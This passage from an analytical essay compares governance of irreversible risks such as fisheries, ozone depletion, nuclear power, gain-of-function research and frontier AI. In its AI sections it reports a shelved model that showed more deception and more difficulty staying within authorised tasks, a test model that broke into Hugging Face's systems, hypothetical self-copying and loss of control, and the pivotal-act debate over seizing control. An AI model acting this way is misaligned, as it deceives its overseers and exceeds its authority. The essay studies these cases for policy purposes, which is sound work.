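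The evidence gives less support to the claim that overexploitation is inevitable. Ludwig and colleagues themselves mentioned record salmon catches in Alaska, though favourable ocean conditions had helped. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), which Hilborn co-wrote, found that the stocks making up half of the reported world catch were, on average, increasing and had reached their target levels. It also found that regions with less-developed management fished about three times as intensively. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) reply in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* that the good average depends on how analysts combine very different stocks. The averages also rely partly on the kind of assessment that Edgar and colleagues found too optimistic.

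Good management therefore seems to help, but often after a stock has declined. Ludwig and colleagues recommended the main methods of adaptive governance, but they objected to waiting for scientific agreement and to calling a plan sustainable without explaining how it would resist the pressures that had ruined earlier ones. Under the timing rule, people who rely on an optimistic estimate lose time before anyone notices. If the true danger is twice the official figure, they have lost a full doubling time, which may be three months or thirty years.

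### The speed of AI

Regulators have had much less time to respond to AI than they had with CFCs. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

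If the best score had grown at a steady rate, it would have doubled at least every six weeks or so. A regulator with a trigger at 10% would have had less than four months before the score reached 70%. If a danger grew this fast and the response took a year, the trigger would have to be set at about one six-hundredth of the dangerous level.

The example shows how quickly a reassuring measurement can become obsolete, although a test score doesn't measure danger and a percentage cannot keep doubling. One general improvement might also have made most of the tasks solvable, in which case the rise is weak evidence about other abilities. The score also depends on how the test is set up. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, the same model scored 100%. It would have crossed an 80% trigger under one setup but not the other, so a rule has to specify the setup as well as the number.

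### A model withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that the model had shown more deception and more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

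OpenAI withheld a release after finding that the model did not meet its standard, which is evidence that adaptive governance can work inside a company. The decision presumably cost OpenAI money, so it is also evidence against the view that commercial pressure always defeats caution. The company needed no treaty or new law, so it could respond much faster than a government. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

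Withholding the model is weaker evidence that the company can prevent irreversible harm. Nobody knows what the model would have done after release, so the tests may have stopped a disaster or merely an unreliable product. Withholding a model also doesn't prevent harm during testing, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was still being tested. The pause in releases was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A short pause is reasonable if the developers fixed the cause of the bad behaviour, but dangerous if they only made the behaviour harder to detect.

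One success is also weak evidence of how often the process works. If a company's tests caught only 5% of dangerous models, they would still have a one in twenty chance of catching the first one. A single success therefore excludes, at 95% confidence, only catch rates below 5%. The public hears about the models that fail a test but may never learn how many dangerous ones passed.

### Triggers without a shared response

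Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published policies that define capability levels at which they must strengthen their safeguards, and they promise to stop or withhold a model if the safeguards are missing. Mengesha credits the companies with clear triggers and named decision-makers, but finds that they plan mainly for their own models and treat each type of hazard separately. Few developers have said what they would do if, for instance, a model copied itself to outside computers but did not improve itself, so companies and governments might first discuss such a case during a crisis.

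AI governance also has a weakness like the one in fisheries. Mengesha notes that under an Anthropic proposal, a developer could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same capability threshold without them. The company has a reason, since its restraint might achieve little if others go ahead. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all when the danger was greatest.

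Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, add that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold can delay action. They also report that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a technology's dangers take a long time to prepare for, this rule may leave them out until it is too late.

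In their own pilot study, researchers assessed which powers and skills governments would need in various AI crises. In most cases, they judged that a government could not use them in time without preparing beforehand. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two people judging each, and did not measure what any government can do.

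Preparation can also be too specific. Pandemic influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, which occurred with COVID-19. Adapting a prepared response to a different danger can take a long time. To remedy this for AI, Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in various scenarios. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Nobody has tried the registry, but it would reveal incompatible plans while there was still time to change them.

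### A limit that is easy to game

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers could pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

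Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Developers already calculate perplexity, and it tends to change more smoothly than scores on particular tasks, both of which are useful in a trigger.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text, so developers could stay within the limit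 while the danger grew.

The objection is strong. Under the timing rule, if gaming makes a danger look a quarter of its true size, people lose two doubling times. If the danger doubles every three months, they lose six months, or half of a twelve-month response. The ozone treaty had a better measure because producers who misreported their sales still could not change what scientists found in the air. An AI limit would need a similar check, such as outside testers who choose the tasks themselves and change them often.

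An agreed numerical limit might help even if it is only roughly right, provided that the parties can revise it quickly. Mengesha cites experiments in which people contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe, and cooperation collapses when they do not know where the threshold is. The Montreal Protocol began with cuts that were too small, but its parties already had a treaty, expert panels and a procedure for making binding changes. For AI, Altman and Brockman have only made a proposal, and the international declarations have not yet set up a comparable system.

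So far, AI developers have shown that they can learn about their own models and sometimes act within weeks. There is much less evidence that a group of competing companies and governments can do the same. The absence of an irreversible disaster is not evidence that they can, because the models may have been unable to cause one, or nobody may have used them that way. The situation looks more like the ozone case before 1985 than after it, except that AI is changing many times faster.

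### What would settle it

People could measure most of the quantities in the timing rule. For every serious warning, developers and regulators could publish the dates when the evidence first existed, when somebody with authority decided what to do, and when the measure took effect. After a few dozen cases, outsiders would know the typical response time and how often responses took longer than the relevant capability took to double. Developers and regulators would need to include warnings that turned out to be false, since a system that responds quickly to everything will soon lose its authority.

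Planting dangers in models would reveal which ones reviewers miss, as planting flaws would for safety cases. An outside institute could secretly give a dangerous tendency to some of the models that a company reviews. If reviewers caught 29 in a row, that would justify 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of dangers of that kind. A few early misses would show that the company's decisions to withhold releases depended partly on luck. The test would not cover tendencies that nobody had thought to plant, so the institute would have to keep inventing new ones.

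Researchers could also repeat for AI what Edgar and colleagues did for fish. They would compare what a developer said at release about a model's capabilities with what others later found it could do. If the errors went equally in both directions, better measurement might be enough. If developers consistently underestimated their most dangerous models, regulators would have to lower the triggers to compensate or have someone other than the developers do the measuring.

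The hardest test of a trigger is whether companies obey it when they have a lot to lose by doing so. Suppose a company reached a published limit while a rival was ahead, stopped for several months, and resumed only after independent testers had confirmed that its safeguards worked. A few such cases at different companies would be strong evidence that AI governance can act in time. If companies instead raised their limits whenever a new model came close, the fisheries would be the better guide to how AI governance will perform.

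## Who decides, and whose options stay open

A company that stops at a published limit falls behind any rival that continues. The guaranteed-solution approach needs someone who can impose the guarantee on that rival, while adaptive governance needs the rival to cooperate, which it can refuse to do. AI researchers have debated this problem unusually directly.

### A single decisive act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, argued for imposing a solution in *AGI Ruin*, which Critch (2022) quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task. Yudkowsky expects that if a careful laboratory builds AGI safely and does nothing else, a careless one will soon build an unsafe version that destroys the world. He therefore thinks the careful laboratory has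 to carry out a "pivotal act", a single act large enough to move humanity onto a safer path. His example is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run.

Yudkowsky argues that nothing milder would work, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other project in the world. If people could stop those projects without AGI, he argues, they could do so now. The laboratory would have to rely on a powerful system the first time it mattered. This is the guaranteed-solution approach at its most demanding, because nobody could rehearse the act at full scale or undo it.

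Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that no weak act would be enough, but concludes that no single institution should attempt a strong one. Critch thinks that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a laboratory intends to burn its rivals' chips, the rivals will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to get AGI first. The laboratory also has to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive could hardly be sure that they would never turn an AI against the laboratory.

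Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger if nobody acts. A pivotal act with a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe is worth attempting if the chance is otherwise 90%, but reckless if it is otherwise 20%. The laboratory would be estimating the danger from its own competitors, and other laboratories would be doing the same. If ten laboratories could each carry out such an act, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is necessary, there is a 40% chance that at least one will go ahead. Bostrom and others call this the "unilateralist's curse". It gives even people who share Yudkowsky's pessimism a strong reason not to leave the decision to any one laboratory.

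### A process spread over many institutions

Critch still wants humanity to change course, but through a "pivotal process" in which many institutions each do part of the work. The example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the devices and installed them in their own territories. Critch thinks a process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would need to fear a sudden takeover.

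Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, control the devices and deal with countries that refused to take part. Yudkowsky had written of burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening, and saw no way to compare Critch's plan until it was equally specific. Other commenters said that if the system were in the United States and the suspected AI in China, shutting down the AI might mean firing a weapon into another country. They also said that the detector would need updates to keep up with new kinds of AI, and that those updates would give attackers a way in.

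Another commenter distinguished between a policy that is unlikely to cause a disaster and one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When the US Food and Drug Administration held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented harm from bad tests but left people without tests. Likewise, a slow, consensual process could do no harm itself but still let a careless laboratory finish first.

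In Critch's defence, the idea of a pivotal act excludes small changes that add up. One critic of the idea imagined a process that persuades a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If that means a fifth of those who are still careless, about 11% of the original number would remain careless after ten years. That would remove most of the danger if each careless developer added a little to it. But if any one careless developer could destroy the world, the process would achieve much less than it seems to, because about five of an initial 50 would remain.

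Critch conceded that the immune system needed a lot more detail, and nobody in this exchange named a process that would clearly be enough or a pivotal act that would be safe to attempt. But the distrust Critch describes begins as soon as rivals learn of a plan for a pivotal act, while the benefit depends on an AI that works perfectly the first time. This favours Critch's view of what laboratories should plan, but leaves open whether a public authority should have the power to shut down dangerous projects.

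### Policing a vulnerable world

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) gives a general argument for such an authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home from glass, metal and a battery, for example, banning them would not have been enough, because some people would have made them anyway.

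According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing something nearly everyone condemns, no reliable system can make states cooperate, and some people would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom discusses two remedies. One is preventive policing thorough enough to intercept anyone preparing mass destruction, which might require constant surveillance of everybody. The other is stronger global governance that could stop states from racing or from ruining a shared environment. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

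The policing would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction and had the means, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom recognises that an authority this powerful could also become a tyranny that nobody could remove, which would itself be an irreversible harm.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look for protection without a central ruler. They were responding to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, but the disagreement is similar. They accept that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does, but they want nobody to control it. They prefer automatic monitors that reveal what they observe only if it meets criteria everyone agreed on beforehand. ThinThread, an early experiment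 at the US National Security Agency, encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the September 2001 attacks and eventually used a similar system without those protections. The technique therefore seems feasible, but an institution that can monitor people without such limits may prefer to do so.

The full plan is a network of defences that also monitor one another and act together against any that malfunction. The designs would be public, and every country would have to switch the network on at the same moment. The main weakness is that if one side is ready first, it could attack instead of waiting, and fear of this gives even peaceful countries a reason to strike early. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and "see no simple answer" to it. Critch raised much the same problem about laboratories.

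For AGI, they argue that anyone able to give a single system the right goal could instead arrange for many systems to check each other. Civilisation already works this way, with no overall goal and with people getting along through voluntary exchanges that benefit both sides. This is a good reply to the assumption that one system must rule. But checks and balances take effect after somebody has misbehaved, so they protect people only when the harm leaves others able to respond.

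### An option that everyone accepts

Advocates of adaptive governance often say that societies should keep open the options acceptable to all parties. An example with three parties and five policies shows that this differs from keeping many options open.

| Party | Policies it accepts | After c becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| X | a, b, c | a, b |
| Y | b, c, d | b, d |
| Z | c, e | e |

Policy c is the only one that all three parties accept. If something makes c impossible, four of the five policies remain and each party can still accept at least one of them, but no policy is acceptable to all three. No party would discover this by checking only its own list. X and Y can still agree on b, and if they prefer b to c, they may be glad that c is gone. Whether they can ignore Z depends on whether Z can do the harm alone.

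Developers can close off a policy option without anyone deciding to reject it. ARIA's plan for verified gatekeepers assumed that developers would not release high-risk AI openly. Once some did, the plan became much harder to carry out, even though many parties might have accepted it.

Options that every party accepts also become rarer as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party has a 60% chance of accepting any given policy, independently of the others. With five policies, three parties have about a 70% chance of sharing at least one, but ten parties have only a 3% chance. Ten parties would need about 200 policies for a 70% chance. Real parties' views are not independent, and nearly all of them want to survive, so their chances are probably better. Still, identifying shared options early and protecting them is likely to be more useful than preserving many options that aren't shared.

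### When there is more to share

Growth might make more options acceptable. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, looks for changes that are "Pareto-preferred", meaning they leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. When resources are fixed, one party can gain only if another loses. But AI might expand the world's resources a thousandfold, and then nearly everyone could gain enormously.

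Drexler measures value on a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling of a party's resources as equally valuable. Suppose two parties each hold half the total, and one considers trying to seize 90%. Assume that if the attempt fails, the conflict uses up all the growth and both keep only what they have now.

| Growth in total resources | Gain from an equal share | Gain from seizing 90% | Seizing pays if its chance of failure is below |
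|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.85 doublings | 100% |
| 50% | 0.58 doublings | 1.43 doublings | 59% |
| Thousandfold | 9.97 doublings | 10.81 doublings | 8% |

Seizing 90% always adds about 0.85 doublings to an equal share. With thousandfold growth, a party has to risk almost ten doublings to try this, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it is very likely to succeed. Even a party left with 10% would have 200 times as much as before. But this argument holds only if aggression is penalized, because an aggressor would lose nothing by trying if the others still shared the gains with it after it failed.

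In a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler adds that the parties must face what is effectively a single decision about the whole expansion. This is awkward for adaptive governance, which works in small steps. If parties bargain again after every 50% of growth and look no further ahead, they face the situation in the second row of the table each time, and aggression is often to their advantage. They would do better to agree first on how to divide the gains and then revise the safety rules as they go.

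Abundance also does little for people who want things that growth cannot supply, such as higher status than others or power over them. Drexler acknowledges this and thinks that effective defences could let unequal parties live together securely, but only sketches how. In the 2018 talk, Drexler set the ambitious aim of finding policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires would accept and that would also make the rural poor well off. Few officials then took such growth seriously, so Drexler wanted unofficial groups to draft agreements that governments could use once events had discredited their existing plans.

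### Vetoes and threats

If a policy has to be acceptable to everyone, anyone can block it and keep the default in place. A party that wants to build can reject every proposal if developers may build whatever nobody has forbidden, and its opponents have the same power if building needs permission. Requiring unanimity therefore favours whoever prefers the default, which is why the burden of proof matters so much in disputes about precaution. The Montreal Protocol weakened the veto by allowing majority votes, but these bound only countries that had chosen to join.

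A country can make almost any agreement acceptable to another by threatening it with something worse. Suppose two countries can share gains of 100 if they agree and would have 40 each if they do not. Each will then reject any share below 40. But if one credibly threatens to wreck the other's economy and leave it with 5, the threatened country will accept a share of 10. An agreement reached this way technically meets the standard, but that should not count in its favor.

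One way to decide is to ask what each party would accept if nobody made threats, but the parties may disagree about who is threatening whom. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations would say that a laboratory building unsafe AGI threatens everyone on Earth without their consent, so destroying its chips is self-defence. The laboratory would see the people planning to destroy its chips as the aggressors. Consent alone cannot settle this, because building the AGI and destroying the chips both impose a serious risk on people who never accepted it. Settling it also requires evidence about how dangerous the laboratory's work is.

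### People who cannot take part

People not yet born will live with an irreversible decision but cannot accept or reject it. Others can speak for them, but nobody can check whether they do so correctly. A more modest approach is to keep later generations able to decide for themselves, as Canada intends to do by keeping its nuclear waste retrievable.

The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, has proposed an aim of this kind called "viatopia". It is an intermediate state in which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. MacAskill contrasts it with designing an ideal society, which people have repeatedly got wrong, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to prioritize when there are many. A viatopia might have very little risk of catastrophe, plenty of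 material wealth, ways to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

This requires more than a viable state, which only has to keep conditions acceptable. A society could stay viable forever without becoming very good. But there is a tension in the idea, because MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which would mean locking some things in to protect the other options.

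Agreement alone may not lead to a very good future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse start from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value that is possible, and ask whether groups with different moral views could still reach one through compromise and trade. If they are right about the narrow range, a policy that everyone can tolerate today may be far from the best one, and making it permanent would be a mistake.

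In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends explicitly temporary commitments. New laws and institutions would lapse after, say, twenty years unless renewed. If AI speeds events up, the limit could be an amount of computing instead of a number of years. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after nineteen years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

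Temporary rules work well for dividing resources and granting powers, because the people who benefit have to justify them again. They are much more dangerous for prohibitions on irreversible harm. If a twenty-year ban has a 90% chance of being renewed each time, it has only a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. For mirror bacteria, a single lapse might be enough to cause irreversible harm. It would be safer to let an authority's powers expire but keep the ban until people vote to lift it. This lets a minority preserve a ban that has outlived its purpose, which is acceptable only when the harm would be severe and irreversible.

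Some parties do not want the future to stay open. A ruler may seek permanent power, and a religious or political movement may want to fix its beliefs permanently. No policy can be acceptable both to them and to the people they would bind, so a standard of acceptability can cover only parties willing to leave others a choice. Forethought's list of ways to keep options open begins with preventing autocracy, so MacAskill does not treat every party's wishes alike. This seems defensible, but somebody must then decide who qualifies, and rival powers will accuse each other of wanting to dominate. MacAskill acknowledges that some measures meant to keep autocracies from dominating could also intensify an arms race.

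### The Paris Call

The most recent attempt at a broad agreement on AI is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

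The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also agreed to support outside testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies said they would share warnings of serious incidents. The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. These measures are useful parts of adaptive governance, but the declaration sets no common limit on risk, so no level of risk would require a signatory to stop. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

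A competing text already existed. On 30 September, Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported that technology executives had signed a "morally binding" agreement in Washington. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the agreement and that Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft then signed in Paris, and Meta did not. The two companies resemble X and Z after the loss of c, since each could support a text but not the same one.

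The resemblance may be superficial, because companies also refuse to sign for diplomatic reasons or because they dislike the host. In 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the voluntary safety commitments in Seoul that the Paris declaration cites. So companies can agree on a shared text when it requires little of them. It would be much harder to get the same companies to accept binding limits on capability, such as those OpenAI's leaders proposed three weeks after Paris, or to get the American and Chinese governments to enforce them.

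The signatories do have some power over those who did not sign. MacAskill points out that the Netherlands and Japan, along with Taiwan and South Korea, control parts of the chip supply chain that AI developers can hardly do without. The Dutch and Japanese governments could make access to their technology depend on accepting outside tests, much as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. The Paris Call contains no such condition, and the US and Chinese governments would probably regard one as a threat.

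## Which kinds of risk suit which approach

Export controls could restrain AI developers because they all depend on the same few suppliers, but would not help against a pathogen that a hobbyist could make at home. Such differences largely explain why societies have controlled some dangerous technologies well and others badly. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this record to knowledge of the harm and control over the technology, the two conditions in Collingridge's dilemma. Control takes technical skill, legal authority and political support, and strong control can sometimes make up for weak knowledge.

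### Dangers that societies have controlled well

Control has been easiest where a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A new engine emits known gases, and chemists can predict where these will go before the engine is sold. Advocates of regulation often fail in their first attempt or two, when opponents can say that the source is too small to matter or that no acceptable remedy exists. Both arguments weaken as the source grows and engineers improve the remedies. Adaptive governance suits these cases, provided the damage stays reversible while the early attempts at regulation fail.

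Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to understand because their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes. Parson counts both as successes because operators have built precaution into the equipment, training and daily routine. The facilities are few or highly standardised, competent organisations run them, and everyone agrees that safety must be strict.

Three accidents dominate the record of civil nuclear power. Parson reports no projected deaths from the radiation released at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. For Fukushima in Japan in 2011, projected radiation deaths round to zero among the public, with perhaps one or two among the workers. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 killed about 35 people quickly, and the United Nations estimated that about 4,000 more would later die of cancer. By comparison, air pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200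 people in 2010. Parson concludes that replacing all those plants with Soviet reactors would save thousands of lives even if there were three Chernobyls a year.

The saving would be only about 1,100 lives a year using the 2010 figure, and it would disappear if each disaster killed 10,000 people, the toll in an earlier UN estimate. The comparison also leaves out most of the harm done by the precautions. Parson attributes about fifty deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima, but the prefecture counts more than 2,000 deaths linked to the aftermath, many of them among evacuees. Coal has still killed far more people than nuclear power.

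Nuclear power's safety record is better evidence about moderately bad accidents than about the worst ones. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, with very large releases of radiation at two sites, or roughly one per 10,000 reactor-years. For a fleet of 400 reactors, that is one every 25 years. This rate cannot show how often a much worse accident might happen. Parson accepts that a few decades may be too short a test, and considers nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons less well controlled than the reactors.

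### Experiments that might have gone wrong

Some scientific experiments have raised fears of a catastrophe that nobody could assess from experience. Parson tentatively considers these experiments well controlled too, because they are publicly funded and the research community is close-knit.

In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, for fear that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. At a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, researchers agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment where they suspected more danger. Some experiments would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the work went on without the feared harm.

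NIH now wants to replace these guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biohazards and to remove "red tape" for low-risk research. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the present guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the draft would also cover natural agents that cause human disease. So the present guidelines are based on the technique that worried people in the 1970s, and a dangerous natural microbe could fall outside them. The draft was still under consideration in mid-November 2026.

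Only the laboratories at Brookhaven and near Geneva could perform the particle collider experiments. Both colliders were still under construction during the safety debates, so physicists could assess the danger without a moratorium. Independent review was harder to arrange. American courts dismissed the Sancho case, a suit against the Large Hadron Collider, on jurisdictional grounds. Arvidsson (2023) lists a lack of disinterested experts among the main obstacles to judging such cases, and the people best able to find a flaw in a collider's safety argument are mostly physicists who want the results.

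The work with recombinant DNA and the colliders went ahead, and no catastrophe followed. Parson concedes that this may have been luck, and that the assessments may have served as a ritual rather than a sound basis for going ahead. Surviving two such decisions is very weak evidence that the assessments were sound. If each decision had carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 64% chance of escaping both. The evidence is stronger for recombinant DNA, because laboratories have since repeated the ordinary experiments in enormous numbers, but that experience is little guide to the safety of new kinds of experiment.

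### Gain-of-function research since the first pause

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to anticipate how pathogens will evolve and to design vaccines, but an altered strain could escape. The best-known experiments made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. When Parson wrote, the US government had stopped funding such work while experts assessed it. Klotz and Koblentz report that the government issued new rules in December 2017 for deciding which experiments to fund. They found the principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

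On 5 May 2025, the day before a later policy was due to take effect, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026), forty projects flagged in 2025 stayed on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

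The new policy combines a prohibition with revisable rules. It bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. These outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, weakening immunity against it, bringing back an extinct agent and creating mirror organisms. Research that might lead to one of these outcomes goes to a single review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. If a funded experiment may have unexpectedly become prohibited research, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Officials must review the policy at least every four years and update it as necessary.

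The prohibition is less firm than it looks, because under the policy possible medical benefits should be weighed against possible harm. Research counts as having the "potential" for a dangerous outcome only if experts would give that outcome a non-trivial likelihood. This leaves out experiments that are highly unlikely to have a dangerous result, although even a small chance matters when the harm could be a pandemic. Researchers also make the first judgement about their own work. The review body may audit up to a quarter of their negative declarations each year, so if it chooses at random, a mistaken declaration has at least a 75% chance of escaping audit.

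Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, says its implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology told the news service CIDRAP that stopping such research carries its own risks because it would weaken the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The complaints that the policy is too strict and that it is too permissive both come from its vagueness, since a scientist who cannot tell where the line is may abandon harmless work, while a bolder one may go ahead with something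 dangerous.

Agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, with entries up to 16 November, still showed the flagged research as paused and NIH's own requirements as pending (Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*).

A larger gap is that the policy mainly controls federal money. The government says that stopping all such research would take new legislation, and it only encourages laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. Parson relied heavily on public funding to explain past success, but also noted that gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200. Controlling the supply of materials is a partial remedy, because a hobbyist who can't buy synthetic DNA or the machines that make it is much less dangerous, whoever funds the work. From July 2027, scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic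 DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, and similar rules for the machines follow in October.

### Dangers that have been hard to control

Societies have had more trouble when the mechanism of harm was new, as it was with ozone depletion. Parson also cites smog from car exhaust, the build-up of pesticides in animals, acid rain and chemicals that disrupt hormones. A new mechanism can involve a familiar substance. Some of the chemicals that Rachel Carson criticised in the 1960s came under suspicion again in the 1990s, when scientists found that they could do a different kind of harm at far lower concentrations. A guarantee written before that discovery could have been correct about the first danger without covering the second.

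Other harms depend mainly on how people respond to a technology. When cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving. Genetic enhancement of children might lead parents into a competition that few of them wanted. Regulators cannot assess these risks by studying the technology alone. They may have to restrict what people do with it, and such restrictions are harder to monitor and more likely to interfere with people's freedom.

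Regulators also struggle with technologies that have no clear boundary, such as synthetic biology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. A rule for all of "AI" may burden a harmless spelling checker and miss a dangerous system that its makers call something else. Researchers easily worked around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. Regulating a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, is usually better than regulating everything that shares a name.

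Parson does not offer these groups as a complete classification, and they overlap. They also give little information about how much time people have to respond and whether stopping the activity ends the danger, both of which matter for irreversible harm.

### Six questions

Six questions cover these points and the conditions each approach needs. The table shows how the answers affect the choice of approach. As before, a ban counts as a kind of guarantee.

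| Question | Favours a guarantee | Favours revision | Leaves neither adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism known? | Yes, well enough to model or to forbid the right act | Partly, and people can safely learn more | No, so nobody knows what to forbid or measure |
| Do small failures give warning? | No | Yes | No, and nobody can model the danger |
| How many actors must comply? | Few, or many who need the same supplies | Many, if each can do only limited harm | Many, if any one of them can cause disaster |
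| Is harm slower than response? | No | Yes | No, and the danger is already present |
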